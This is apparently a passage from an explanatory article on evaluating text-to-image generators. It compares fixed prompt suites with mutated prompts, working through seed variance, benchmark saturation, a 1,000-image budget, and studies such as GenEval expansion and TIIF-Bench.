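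Scores also depend on the random seed. *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models* (2025) reports that even with 1,000 prompts, changing the seeds changed how CLIPScore and a question-based score ranked some generators. GenEval's overall score varies by 0.01 to 0.02 between seeds, which is close to the lead of 0.02 or 0.03 often claimed for new generators.

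Hard test suites also become less useful as generators improve. Hu and colleagues cite a strict score of 74.6% for GPT-Image-2 on GenExam, a 2025 suite of exam-style prompts. On GenOlympiad, the GPT-Image series' scores have already risen from 5.2 to 14.9.

Mutated prompts also find fewer failures as generators improve. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got only 3.3% of GenEval's expanded prompts wrong. At that error rate on simple prompts, chance alone would make the results for the original and mutated prompts disagree in about 6% of pairs, and mutations that don't make the prompts harder will find few other disagreements. The tester can add objects until the generator fails again, but will mostly learn that it struggles with crowded scenes.

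### A budget of 1,000 images

Suppose a tester can generate at most 1,000 pictures. They could use 1,000 fixed prompts and generate one picture for each. Alternatively, they could take 100 source prompts, make four mutations of each, and generate two pictures for every source and mutated prompt (100 × 5 × 2 = 1,000).

Say 20% of pictures are wrong. For the fixed prompts, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 1,000) = 2.5 percentage points

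The mutation plan has only 100 independent scenes. If errors on pictures from the same source prompt have a correlation of 0.5, whether or not the prompt changed, the margins are:

| Quantity | 1,000 fixed prompts | 100 source prompts with mutations |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on unmutated prompts | ±2.5 points | ±6.8 points |
| Difference between two generators, using all pictures | ±3.5 points | ±8.2 points |
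| Average effect of one mutation operator | no direct estimate | ±5.5 points |
| Disagreement when the prompt stays the same | no estimate | from 500 pairs |

(The second row treats the two generators' errors as independent. If both fail on the same prompts, the margins shrink.)

The fixed prompts are clearly better for choosing between generators. They also cover ten times as many scenes, so they are more likely to reveal unexpected kinds of failure. But if three-object prompts fail more often than two-object prompts, the tester can't tell whether the third object is responsible, because the scenes differ in other ways too. The mutation plan lets the tester determine this, and the second picture of each prompt controls for chance.

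Two pictures per prompt are too few to show that a mutation caused a failure on one particular prompt. The strongest evidence would be two correct source pictures and two wrong follow-up pictures. If every prompt fails 20% of the time and the mutations have no effect, this result still occurs with probability 0.8² × 0.2², or 2.6%. With 400 mutated prompts, the tester can expect about ten such cases.

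The first plan also requires preparing 1,000 answer keys, while the second requires four rules, plus 100 answer keys if the tester wants to catch errors that appear in both pictures. Either plan would take about 59,500 readings with a checker as thorough as GenOlympiad's.

### Mutating a fixed suite

Testers can combine both methods by taking prompts from a fixed suite, changing them in a known way, and using the existing answer key for both the original and changed versions.

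Kamath and colleagues expanded the prompts in GenEval, although they didn't call it mutation. Six generators drew pictures from the original and expanded prompts, and people judged both sets against the original prompts. With the expanded prompts, the share of images judged correct rose from 73.1% to 95.3% for Flux.1-dev and from 93.1% to 96.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, shrinking the gap between them from 20 points to 1.4. Flux evidently could draw most of these scenes when given a fuller description, although results from the original suite alone would have suggested that it couldn't.

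For TIIF-Bench, Wei and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract objects, attributes and relations from the prompts of existing suites, sorted them into ten pools, and recombined them in 36 ways. Each new prompt has a short and a long version. For example, "The birds are more numerous than the fish" becomes a long sentence about dawn light on feathers and fish below rippling water. The checks cover what the two versions share, so in principle the long version should pass whenever the short one does. Generators with higher overall scores were less sensitive to length. On the birds and fish prompt, PixArt-Sigma and Stable Diffusion 3.5 gave different results for the two versions, while DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image-1 drew both correctly.

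*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* also compares clean and altered image descriptions, but only by their CLIPScore.

GenOlympiad would be a good suite to mutate next. Its scoring programs already calculate sums, counts and angles, so changing the dice total from 131 to 112 would mean editing only one number in the key. That would produce new versions of the hardest prompts with little work. A tester could also reveal the number on each die and measure how many of the failures disappear.

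No published study appears to compare mutated prompts with a fixed suite using equal resources. The reported failure rates can't be used to compare them, because Hu and colleagues kept only tasks that generators had already struggled with, while MetaLogic's violation rates count disagreements between pairs. A fair comparison would give both methods the same number of pictures and the same checker, include the hours spent writing prompts and keys, and count the distinct faults each finds.
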